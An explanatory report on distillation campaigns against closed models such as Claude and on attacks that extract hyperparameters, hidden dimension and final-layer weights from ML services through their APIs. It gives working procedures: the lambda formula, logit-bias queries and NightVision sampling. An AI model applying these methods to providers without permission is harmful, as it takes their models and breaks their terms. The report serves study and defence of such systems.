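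The benefit of copying a teacher's reasoning depends on the teacher having real reasoning to copy. When Li and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 to think step by step in 2023, it mostly repeated its answer, and the students gained about a point. Written reasoning doesn't always help agents either. The main student in Open-SWE-Traces scored 59.3% on SWE-bench Verified when it reasoned before acting and 61.7% when it didn't, and the gap was nearly ten points on the multilingual test. Ahmad and colleagues suspect that learning to reason takes more training than learning to act. For agents, the record of actions may therefore be more valuable to copy than the reasoning, and customers can see it even when a provider hides the reasoning.

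### What providers and governments report

None of the experiments above required confidential information. The accusations concern closed models whose terms forbid using their output to train competitors. According to the providers, the accused companies got access to these models mainly through resellers and networks of fraudulent accounts.

The most detailed reports come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them, totaling about 190 million exchanges.

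| Report | Company | Period | Exchanges | Targets named by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | not given | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |
| February | Moonshot | not given | over 3.4 million | agents and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| February | MiniMax | not given | over 13 million | agentic coding, tool use |
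| September | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | reasoning in agentic tasks, software engineering, long tasks |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | reasoning |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | reasoning |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | reasoning, cybersecurity |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | conversations and coding sessions |

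About four fifths of the February exchanges came from MiniMax, which targeted agentic coding and tool use. Moonshot's exchanges covered coding among other things, but Anthropic gives no breakdown. Anthropic also reports that when it released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In between, Anthropic had written to US lawmakers about Alibaba. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) gives the letter's figure as 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. This period overlaps with the one covered by the September count, so adding the two numbers could count some exchanges twice.

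The number of exchanges is only a rough guide to the number of training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to have Claude clean up text it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its answers, so part of that traffic served customers as well as training. The counts also leave out the transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude that SenseTime, another of the seven, bought from data vendors. Anthropic gives no number for those.

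Anthropic was in a good position to count the exchanges because they passed through its own systems. It linked them to particular companies through network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from industry partners, but it describes this evidence without publishing the underlying records. An outsider would find it harder to judge how much the answers improved the accused companies' models.

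Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, notes that Google and OpenAI published their own evidence of systematic campaigns in the same month as Anthropic's first report. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, active since early July, to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. OpenAI linked part of the operation to Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link.

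The US government took up the matter in April 2026, when a White House memo accused China of a deliberate, industrial-scale campaign, according to the security association ASIS. The strongest official statement followed on 8 September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They allege that these companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and they call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

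The allegations against four of the six companies involve coding. The agencies write that Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax distilled software engineering skills, and that StepFun wanted better coding and agentic functions for its Step 4 model.

Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 by distilling other models between late 2024 and mid-2025, and they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among those models. Both came out in the second half of 2025, months after R1, so they might have contributed to later versions of DeepSeek's models but not to the original R1. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download.

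Anthropic's two reports contain no response from the companies they accuse. A May commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai gives a Chinese academic view. It describes distillation as widely accepted in the industry, puts "intellectual property theft" in quotation marks, and presents the affair as a technical dispute that Washington has turned into policy. The American reports object to the fraud, the broken terms of service and the scale, not to distillation itself.

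### How much of the rivals' ability came from copying?

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. The scale and sophistication show how much the companies wanted the data, but not how much it helped them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

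Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, estimated how much data was involved in his Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He treated DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. He thought this was enough to improve a model meaningfully, but not a crucial factor in what the Chinese companies could do.

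That estimate dates from February. Under the same assumption, the 190 million exchanges in the September report come to between 2 and 5 trillion tokens, at least ten times as many. The assumption is less reliable for agents because one job takes many exchanges. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges was a single turn in a job as long as those in Open-SWE-Traces, Alibaba would have collected between 1.2 and 2.6 million complete trajectories. That is 6 to 12 times as many as Open-SWE-Traces contains, and those were enough to raise a 30B model's score by about ten points, so the argument that there was too little data to matter no longer holds for Alibaba.

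Lambert's other arguments don't depend on the count. Developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The attempts have to be the model's own, so stolen transcripts can't replace them. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation helps earlier, in the fine-tuning that gives a model its first competence in a new field, and he expects its share of the final result to keep shrinking. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Open projects have had trouble improving their student models by switching to stronger teachers, and sometimes a smaller teacher works better.

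Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that data from leading models is a good starting point for reasoning, but doesn't think losing it would hold Chinese companies back much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing this data would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies, which have plenty of their own data.

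Anthropic's reports partly answer the point about reinforcement learning. They describe DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi using Claude to grade other models' answers, and Alibaba using it to help build the environments in which its models are trained. A closed model can contribute to reinforcement learning in these ways without supplying the attempts. Lambert doubts that the graders add much and thinks the numbers he had seen are consistent with small experiments. Anthropic also reports that, in its own research, distillation brings significant gains in coding, agentic work and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

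The NSA, CISA and the FBI write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect on it. Anthropic writes that the stolen reasoning went into Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. However, the exchanges Anthropic counted from May to July came too late to explain Qwen 3.5, which NVIDIA's researchers had already used as a teacher for a data set they published in June. Earlier copying might explain it.

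The sceptics seem right that fine-tuning on copied answers can't by itself produce a leading model. Even student models trained with permission, and with every advantage, stayed well below their teachers on agentic work. But fine-tuning in the same experiments raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by 10 to 34 points, so far larger collections of answers from better teachers were probably useful to companies with the skill to use them.

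### What it would take to measure the contribution

A direct test of how much the copied data helps would train the same base model twice, once with Claude's answers and once with whatever the company would have used instead, such as answers from open models. Everything else would stay the same, so the difference between the two models would show what the company loses without access to Claude. The tests would have to run the models' code on problems that neither model could have seen. They would also have to be done both after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning might erase an early advantage or build on it.

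Only the accused companies could run this test on their own models, and they would need records of which exchanges they kept after filtering and used in training. Providers could approximate it. For example, Anthropic could fine-tune one copy of an open base model on a million of Claude's coding trajectories and another copy on a million from an open teacher model, then publish both scores. Its remark about significant gains suggests that it has already done some of this work.

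Outsiders can look in a finished model for traces of another model whose output it was trained on. Lee, Zhou and colleagues propose a framework for this in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, part of which examines what a model reveals about its identity. Several Chinese models have identified themselves as Claude, which Lambert takes as a sign of fine-tuning on Claude's output. Such traces can show that a model was trained on another model's text, but not how much the training improved it. They also don't show where the text came from, since people post chatbots' answers on the web.

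Permitted distillation makes it even harder to tell where a model's behavior came from. Both teacher models in Open-SWE-Traces come from companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude. If the accusations are true, an American company has trained its student models partly on Claude's behavior without querying Claude.

The best evidence of how much copying matters may come from the models that the accused companies start training from now on. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new defences have cut the data that distillers collect from Claude by 90% to 99%. If copying was the core of the accused companies' work, their new models should fall further behind the American ones, though the change should be hard to see if Lambert and Beren are right. The companies could obscure the result by distilling other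 closed models, or the open ones that they and their competitors have already published.

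## Can an outsider recover the regularisation setting a model was trained with?

An outsider can recover the regularisation strength of a simple model almost exactly, but only with both the training data and the model's outputs. Wang and Gong showed this in 2018 for regressions, support vector machines and small neural networks. Their calculation assumes that training ends at an exact minimum, which large networks often don't reach. For those networks, other researchers have trained classifiers that predict the settings from the network's outputs.

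### What the attacker already knows

The attacker here is the cloud customer who uploaded the training data and knows the algorithm, so they have much more than query-only access. The only thing they don't know is λ (lambda), the regularisation strength.

λ is worth stealing because the platform's search for it usually takes more computation than any other part of training. In five-fold cross-validation, a common method, the platform splits the data into five parts and trains five times for each candidate λ, each time testing on a different part and training on the other four. Trying 20 values therefore takes 100 training runs. A customer who already has a good λ needs only one run, and both Amazon and Microsoft let customers supply their own value.

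The attack fails if the customer doesn't know the algorithm. Wang and Gong suspect that no attack could succeed in some of these cases. A logistic regression with one λ and a support vector machine with another might have the same weights after training on the same data, and the customer then couldn't tell from the weights which algorithm was used.

### Solving for lambda

Training looks for the weights $w$ that minimise a sum of two terms:

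$$\mathcal{L}(w) = L(w) + \lambda R(w)$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the training data and $R$ is the penalty on large weights. At the minimum, the slope of this sum is zero in every direction. If $b$ lists the slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and $a$ lists the slopes of the penalty, then

$$b + \lambda a = 0$$

The attacker can compute $a$ and $b$ from the data, the algorithm and the weights, so λ is the only unknown. A model with 50 weights gives 50 equations for this one number. In practice the equations disagree slightly, and least squares finds the value that fits them best overall:

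$$\hat{\lambda} = -(a^{\top}a)^{-1}a^{\top}b$$

Suppose a ridge regression, which uses squared errors as its loss and squared weights as its penalty, has one feature and no intercept. It is trained with λ = 1 on the inputs 1 and 2, whose correct outputs are 2 and 3. Training minimises $(2-w)^2 + (3-2w)^2 + w^2$, which gives a weight of 8/6, or about 1.333. The attacker halves both slopes to get $b = 5w - 8 = -1.333$ for the loss and $a = w = 1.333$ for the penalty, and the formula returns exactly 1. If the attacker sees the weight only as 1.3, then $b$ is −1.5, $a$ is 1.3, and the formula returns about 1.15.

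Wang and Gong proved two theorems about the size of this error. If the weights are an exact minimum, the formula returns the exact λ, because substituting $b = -\lambda a$ makes everything else cancel. If the weights differ from the nearest minimum $w^*$ by a small amount $\Delta w$, the error is proportional to that difference, apart from a much smaller remainder:

$$\hat{\lambda} - \lambda = \Delta w^{\top}\,\nabla\hat{\lambda}(w^*) + O(\lVert \Delta w \rVert^2)$$

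In the example, the estimate falls by 4.5 for each unit increase in the weight. Rounding lowered the weight by 0.033, so the theorem predicts an error of 0.15. The actual error is 0.154.

Some penalties and losses have kinks, where the slope is undefined. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, so its slope is +1 for a positive weight, −1 for a negative one and undefined at zero. Wang and Gong leave out the weights that are zero. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is zero for training examples that the model classifies correctly with enough margin and rises in a straight line for the rest. They leave out any example exactly on the kink. For Elastic Net, a regression with both an L1 and an L2 (squared) penalty, they turn $a$ into a matrix with one column per penalty and solve for both strengths at once.

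Wang and Gong tested the attack on six public data sets with seven values of λ, from 0.001 to 1,000. For the regressions, the estimates of λ were within one part in 10,000 of the true value. Ridge regression gave the most accurate results because its weights can be calculated exactly with a formula, whereas most of the other algorithms approach the minimum in steps and stop slightly short of it. The attack also worked on weights that they had first stolen by equation solving.

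### Train, steal, retrain

A customer can use the attack to get a well-tuned model without paying for a search on the full data:

1. Upload a small random sample of the data, and let the platform search for λ and train a model on the sample.
2. Recover the model's weights from its answers, if the platform doesn't reveal them.
3. Compute λ from the weights and the sample.
4. Upload all the data with this λ, and pay for a single training run.

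Wang and Gong tried this on Amazon Machine Learning with a logistic regression and the Bank data set of 45,210 records, using half for training and half for testing. SigOpt, a separate tuning service for Amazon's platform, did the search. The sample was 3% of the training data, about 680 records, and 200 prediction queries were enough to recover the weights. For comparison, they also let the service do everything on a 15% sample, which cost about the same.

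| Method | Training cost | Relative accuracy error |
|---|---|---|
| Search and training on all the data | $1.02 | – |
| Search and training on 15% of the data | $0.15 | 5.1% |
| Train, steal, retrain with a 3% sample | $0.16 | 0.92% |

The last column gives each model's loss of accuracy relative to the full service. If the full service were right on 90% of test records, a 5.1% loss would mean about 85.4%, and a 0.92% loss about 89.2%. The $0.16 includes $0.02 for the queries.

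Stealing λ works better than plain subsampling because the small sample affects only λ, and accuracy doesn't depend much on getting λ exactly right. In plain subsampling, the small sample also determines the weights. Stealing λ also avoids more computation as the data set grows, since the computation needed for the search rises faster than the number of records. In simulations with a support vector machine on the same data set, a 1% sample gave almost the same accuracy as the full search with about a fifteenth of the computation.

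The Amazon experiment shows that the method works, but not that it was worth using, because a laptop could easily search for λ on 680 records at no charge. Stealing the value is worthwhile only if even the sample is too large for the customer's own computers, or if the platform's search is better than any the customer could run. Wang and Gong accept that the customer must lack either computing power or expertise. The method itself requires expertise, though they point out that someone could sell it as a service.

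### Rounding the weights

The second theorem also suggests that a platform can defend itself by rounding the weights, which moves them away from the minimum and makes the estimate of λ less accurate. Wang and Gong rounded the weights to between one and five decimal places. Even at one decimal place, the models' accuracy or squared error changed by less than 2%.

How well rounding protects λ depends on the penalty. On a diabetes data set, rounding to one decimal multiplied the error in the attacker's estimate of λ by about 10¹¹ for ridge regression, which has an L2 penalty, but only by about 100 for LASSO, which has an L1 penalty. The factor for ridge regression overstates the effect of rounding, because the error was almost zero beforehand. Even after rounding, LASSO remained exposed, since the attacker's estimates were within about 0.1% of the true value.

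The reason is the denominator $a^{\top}a$. With an L2 penalty, the entries of $a$ are proportional to the weights, which are often small, and dividing by a small number magnifies any error. With an L1 penalty, every entry is +1 or −1. Suppose the correct outputs in the earlier example were ten times smaller, 0.2 and 0.3, with λ still 1. The ridge weight is then 0.133, which rounds to 0.1, and the formula returns 3. With an L1 penalty, the weight is 0.06, which also rounds to 0.1, but the formula returns 0.6. The L1 estimate is much closer to the true value of 1, even though rounding changed the L1 weight more.

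The effect of rounding also depends on the loss function. On another data set, rounding to one decimal place multiplied the error by about 100,000 for logistic regression and a million for a support vector machine with a squared hinge loss, but by only 100 for one with the ordinary hinge loss.

Rounding doesn't remove the financial incentive either. With weights rounded to one decimal, a customer who sampled 10% of the Bank data still came within about 0.1% of the full service's accuracy with a sixth of the computation. A platform that hides its weights would also have to use the rounded ones for its own predictions, because otherwise a customer could recover the unrounded weights by solving equations.

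### Why the equation breaks down for deep networks

The only neural networks in these experiments had a single hidden layer. Larger networks often finish training at a point where the slope is not zero. If a slope $r$ is left over, so that $b + \lambda a = r$, the formula no longer returns λ but

$$\hat{\lambda} = \lambda - \frac{a^{\top}r}{a^{\top}a}$$

If training in the original ridge example had stopped early, at a weight of 1.2, the attacker would have computed a λ of 1.67.

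*Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) measured the size of the slope during training. It fell for the language model BERT and for a classifier of small photographs, provided the training method was good. It hardly fell for GPT-2 and rose for a classifier trained on ImageNet, although both models were still improving. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) offers one explanation. When training includes a penalty on the weights, the points of zero slope can lie in valleys so narrow that training at ordinary step sizes jumps over them.

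The penalty also works differently in these models. Developers usually apply it as weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. This is equivalent to an L2 penalty under the simplest training method, but not under Adam, which is common in language model training. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, found that in language models that see most of their data only once, weight decay acts like a change in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, rather than limiting overfitting. An attacker would therefore have to separate its effect from that of the learning rate, as well as obtain the weights and the training data.

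The setting is still worth knowing because the usual default is not always the best value. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) tested language models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The best weight decay values for pre-training were between 0.5 and 1.0, compared with a usual default of 0.1.

Someone who has a network's weights can infer other training settings without solving for a minimum. *Classifying the classifier* (2020) trained classifiers on small slices of a network's weights, and they could identify how the developer had initialised the network and which training method the developer had used. Queries don't reveal a large network's weights, so an outsider's classifier would have to use the network's answers instead.

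### Guessing settings from the answers

*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) uses a classifier, called a metamodel, to infer a network's settings from its outputs. The metamodel can learn to do this from examples if networks with different settings answer the same inputs in recognisably different ways.

Oh and colleagues trained 10,000 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, varying the design, the training method and the amount of data. Each took about five minutes to train, or 40 days in total on one graphics processor. They discarded networks with less than 98% accuracy and combined some of the others into groups that answer jointly, which gave them 11,282 models. They used 5,000 of these to train the metamodel. For each one, the metamodel received the probabilities the model gave to the ten digits on 100 fixed images, and was trained to predict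 12 settings. They tested it on 1,000 models it had not seen.

In a second version, they also adjusted the pixels of the 100 images so that the answers would reveal more. This adjustment requires full access to the attacker's own networks but only queries to the target. The table shows how often the metamodel predicted some of the settings correctly.

| Setting | Guessing | Labels only | Probabilities | Probabilities, adjusted images |
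|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function (4 options) | 25.0% | 31.2% | 80.6% | 88.4% |
| Dropout (yes or no) | 50.0% | 56.9% | 94.6% | 95.8% |
| Max pooling (yes or no) | 50.0% | 58.8% | 94.9% | 99.5% |
| Number of convolutional layers (3 options) | 33.3% | 38.9% | 67.1% | 80.3% |
| Optimiser (3 options) | 33.3% | 36.1% | 71.8% | 79.3% |
| Batch size (3 options) | 33.3% | 35.3% | 50.4% | 54.3% |
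| Average of all 12 settings | 34.9% | 39.5% | 73.4% | 80.1% |

Each neuron applies an activation function, such as ReLU, to its input. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image. The optimiser uses slopes to update the weights, and the batch size is the number of training examples used for each update. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, is a form of regularisation. An outsider can learn from answers alone whether a network of this kind used dropout, but the metamodel did not predict the strength of a regularisation penalty.

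A provider that returns only labels reveals much less, because accurate classifiers agree on nearly every digit. Inference from the least likely digit averaged 54.4% accuracy, against 39.5% from the most likely one. Even a single label can be enough if the attacker designs the image well. Oh and colleagues made one image that networks with max pooling tended to label "1" and networks without it "0", and the label correctly identified whether a network used max pooling 94.8% of the time.

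The metamodel can only predict options the attacker thought of. It worked fairly well when the target differed somewhat from its training examples. When the targets had more layers than any network in its training set, the version with adjusted images kept about 81% of its advantage over guessing when predicting the other settings.

In another test, Oh and colleagues used 19 public ImageNet classifiers from five architecture families. With 100 queries, a metamodel identified the family correctly 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Knowing the family made adversarial examples slightly more effective, raising the target's error rate from 82.2% to 85.7%.

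### When the training data are unknown

Oh and colleagues trained their example networks on the same collection of digits as the targets. In *DREAM*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested a metamodel without that advantage. They trained it on the answers of networks that had learned from cartoons. It was right about 80% of the time on other networks trained on cartoons, but only about 40% of the time, close to guessing, on networks trained on photographs or sketches.

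Their own method assumes that the attacker knows which classes the target recognises, but not which images it was trained on. The attacker collects images of those classes in several styles and trains networks on each style. An encoder, trained to remove information that identifies the style, then converts the networks' outputs into features. The metamodel predicts the settings from these features.

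Across seven tests, the method's average accuracy was between 48% and 57%, against 39.8% for guessing. It identified the right optimiser out of three 38% to 47% of the time and was right about dropout 56% to 65% of the time, so an attacker could not rely on any single prediction. Accuracy was higher for small vision transformers, a newer design for image networks, at 57% for the optimiser and 69% for dropout. Training the example networks for one set of tests took about 45 days on one graphics processor, at five minutes per network. Language models take far longer to train, so most attackers would be unable to train thousands of them as examples.

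Even weak predictions of a model's design can help someone copy it. In one test on digits, Li, Yu and colleagues trained substitutes without any real data. A substitute with a random design reached 45.9% accuracy, one with the design their method predicted reached 62.8%, and one with the target's true design reached 68.5%. The design mattered much less in Orekondy and colleagues' experiments, where the substitutes were pretrained on public images.

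Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*, looked for settings that would reproduce a target's behaviour. Their targets were large public image networks that a developer had fine-tuned on a small data set. The attacker has similar data and knows the network's design, but not the batch size or learning rate. For each candidate pair of settings, the attacker fine-tunes a model and compares its losses with the target's on the same data. Treating both sets of losses as bell curves, with means $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ and variances $\sigma_S^2$ and $\sigma_T^2$, the attacker picks the settings that minimise the KL divergence between them:

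$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(\mu_S-\mu_T)^2}{\sigma_S^2} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_S^2} - \ln\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_S^2} - 1\right]$$

Sixteen candidates were enough, and finding them took about 320 short training runs. For membership inference, models trained with the chosen settings worked almost as well as models trained with the target's real settings. Settings chosen for the highest accuracy did much worse, which suggests that the matched settings reflect something specific to the target. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that hiding these settings does not protect privacy. Their test requires only that the chosen settings produce a model that behaves like the target, so the values may differ from the developer's.

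## Can an outsider infer the size and shape of a language model?

In early 2024, a customer who could see log probabilities and set a logit bias could measure a language model's hidden dimension exactly for as little as a dollar, without training any example networks. Providers then restricted their APIs. Newer methods use sampled tokens, response times or a model's knowledge of obscure facts. Outsiders can also use them to estimate the number of layers and parameters, but those estimates are often wrong by half or more.

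### How logits reveal the hidden dimension

A language model gets its logits $z$ by multiplying a hidden vector $h$ by a final matrix $W$:

$$z = Wh$$

Only $h$ changes from one prompt to the next, and it holds just $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the hidden dimension. Take a model with a hidden dimension of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

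| Prompt | Hidden vector | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 1) |
| B | (1, 3) | (1, 3, 4, −2) |
| C | (0, 5) | (0, 5, 5, −5) |

If a model had a hidden dimension of two, its logits for any prompt would be a weighted sum of its logits for two independent prompts, A and B. For example, the logits for prompt C might be twice those for B minus those for A. In the same way, the logits of a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 span at most 4,096 independent directions, however many prompts it receives and however large its vocabulary is. An outsider who sees only the logits can find the hidden dimension by counting those directions.

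Log probabilities work just as well, once the outsider has subtracted each answer's average to remove the constant by which they differ from logits.

Real answers contain rounding errors, so none of them is an exact mixture of the others. Attackers therefore compute the singular values of the collected answers, which measure how far the answers extend in each of several perpendicular directions. For the three answers in the table, the singular values are about 10.4, 3.5 and 0, so the answers extend in only two directions. Rounding errors would turn the zero into a very small number, so attackers look for the point where the values suddenly drop.

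Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048. Each of the first 2,048 answers added a direction, and after that the number of sizeable singular values stopped growing. The method was off by at most one on five of six open models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden dimension of 768. The method estimated 757 because, at the model's usual precision, the last few directions are too weak to tell from rounding errors.

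The same calculation yields the final matrix, but only in a scrambled form. If someone doubled the first column of $W$ in the example and halved the first number in every hidden vector, all the logits would stay the same. More generally, for any invertible $d \times d$ matrix $G$,

$$Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h)$$

so the attacker recovers $WG$ without knowing $G$. This is what it means to recover the layer "up to a linear transformation". With a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, $W$ contains 131 million numbers and the unknown $G$ contains 17 million.

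Carlini and colleagues proved that queries alone cannot remove this ambiguity completely, because changes to the other layers can cancel out a rotation of the hidden vectors. They suggest that the format of the stored weights might help resolve it. Providers often store weights in only 4 or 8 bits, and a wrong $G$ would give numbers that don't fit that format. Finding the right $G$ is computationally hard in general, though perhaps not in every case.

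Logits can also reveal which kind of normalization a model uses just before the final matrix. Many models use LayerNorm, which removes the average of the hidden vector and with it one dimension, while others use RMSNorm, which doesn't. If the attacker subtracts the average answer from all the answers, the number of directions they span falls by one for a LayerNorm model and stays the same for an RMSNorm model. OpenAI's ada and babbage turned out to use LayerNorm.

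### Getting logits out of a restricted API

No production API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned complete lists of logits. OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and accepted a logit bias. The attackers added the same large bias $B$ to four tokens at a time, which lifted them into the visible list beside the token that was already likeliest. If $y_i$ is the log probability of one of the four and $y_R$ that of the original favourite, then

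$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

because the constant that separates logits from log probabilities is the same for both tokens and cancels. Working through a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens in fours takes 25,000 queries per prompt. An attacker who wants only the hidden dimension can stop after slightly more than $d$ tokens.

Carlini and colleagues also found an attack for a much stricter API, which returns only the top token's log probability and allows a bias of 0 or −1 and nothing else. Let $N$ be the sum of $e^{z_i}$ over the whole vocabulary, and let $p$ be the probability of the token that interests the attacker. That token contributes $pN$ to the sum. Lowering its logit by 1 divides its contribution by $e$, so the sum becomes $N\left(1 + (1/e - 1)p\right)$. The top token's own logit stays the same, so its log probability before and after is

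$$y = z_{\text{top}} - \ln N$$

$$y' = z_{\text{top}} - \ln N - \ln\left(1 + (1/e - 1)\,p\right)$$

Subtracting the second line from the first and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{e^{\,y-y'} - 1}{1/e - 1}$$

Suppose a model has three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Lowering the last logit by 1 raises the top token's log probability from −0.408 to −0.349, and the formula gives the last token a probability of 0.09, which is correct. The method takes one query per token, but for a rare token the difference between $y$ and $y'$ is so small that rounding can hide it. In tests, it recovered logits to about 6 bits of precision, compared with 23 bits for the method that uses five log probabilities.

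An attacker does not need log probabilities if the API accepts a logit bias. Raising a token's bias until the model picks that token shows how far its logit was below the highest one. The best version of this search took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as the method that uses five log probabilities.

### What the attacks found in OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five models that the company offered on 1 January 2024.

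| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of extracting the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers extracted the full matrix only from ada and babbage. After they aligned each copy with the real matrix by choosing the best $G$, the typical error was below 0.001.

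Finlayson and colleagues measured another version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. The API gave slightly different answers to the same query, probably because several copies of the model were running on different hardware. To avoid mixing answers from different copies, the researchers left the two most likely tokens without a bias in every query and used the gap between those tokens' log probabilities to identify which copy had answered.

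They found that the singular values from nearly 6,000 answers dropped between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, since developers often choose powers of two and faulty answers can only raise the count. The guess is plausible but not established, because it would take about 500 faulty answers to explain the gap, and OpenAI didn't use a power of two for babbage-002.

They then reasoned that most known models of this width have about 7 billion parameters, so gpt-3.5-turbo probably uses a similar number for each token. Its total could be much higher if it is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative blocks of weights and uses only a few of them per token. For example, the open models Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-30B-A3B both have a hidden dimension of 2,048, but the first has 1.2 billion parameters and the second has 30.5 billion.

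The space that the answers span may be more useful to a customer than its dimension, because it can identify the model. Finlayson and colleagues could tell from one complete answer which saved training stage of a small Pythia model produced it. If a service's logits change but stay in the same space, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. A new space suggests that the provider has retrained the whole model or replaced it.

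### Which log probabilities APIs return now

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive after Carlini and colleagues disclosed it to them. Among other defenses, the paper suggested refusing any request that combines a logit bias with log probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the attack being inefficient without log probabilities. They warned that this protection is weaker than it looks, because once someone has mapped the space of a model's outputs and shared the result, others can work out a complete output from about $d$ of its entries.

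*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now return only the log probability of each token the model picks, and no longer accept a logit bias. OpenAI is a partial exception, because its reference page still lists up to 20 log probabilities and a logit bias, though not every model supports them. Even when a model supports both, the cheap attacks work only if the bias affects the returned log probabilities.

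When an API returns 20 logits, they can reveal more than the model's dimensions. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), classifiers trained on the top 20 logits could predict, better than chance and from as few as 100 examples, attributes of the input that the query had not asked about.

### Measuring the hidden dimension from sampled tokens

Ellis and colleagues designed an attack called NightVision for the most restricted of these APIs. It uses only the log probability of each sampled token and the time the service takes to respond. The calculation still needs a table with one row per prompt, one column per token and no gaps, but the attacker can no longer ask for a particular token's score. The attack gets around this by sampling until the same tokens have turned up for many different prompts:

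1. Search for 20,000 prompts that leave the model very unsure what comes next. Strings of five random characters from sets such as emoji, Braille and Hebrew work well.
2. Send each prompt up to a million times at a temperature of 2, and record every sampled token with its log probability.
3. Put the results in a table and delete the row or column with the largest share of gaps. Repeat until there are no gaps left. The remaining columns are the common set, which must contain more than $d$ tokens.
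4. Compute the singular values of the table, or their squares, and estimate $d$ from them.

The choice of prompts matters more than the temperature. For one suitable prompt, the 100 most likely tokens accounted for 68% of the probability at the normal temperature and 14% at a temperature of 2. For an unsuitable prompt, the figures were 95% and 34%, so most of the vocabulary would hardly ever appear.

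The last step is also harder than in the earlier attacks because the values decline smoothly, without a sudden drop. Ellis and colleagues instead look for the sharpest bend in a transformed version of the curve, then round the result up to a multiple of 128, because most developers choose such numbers.

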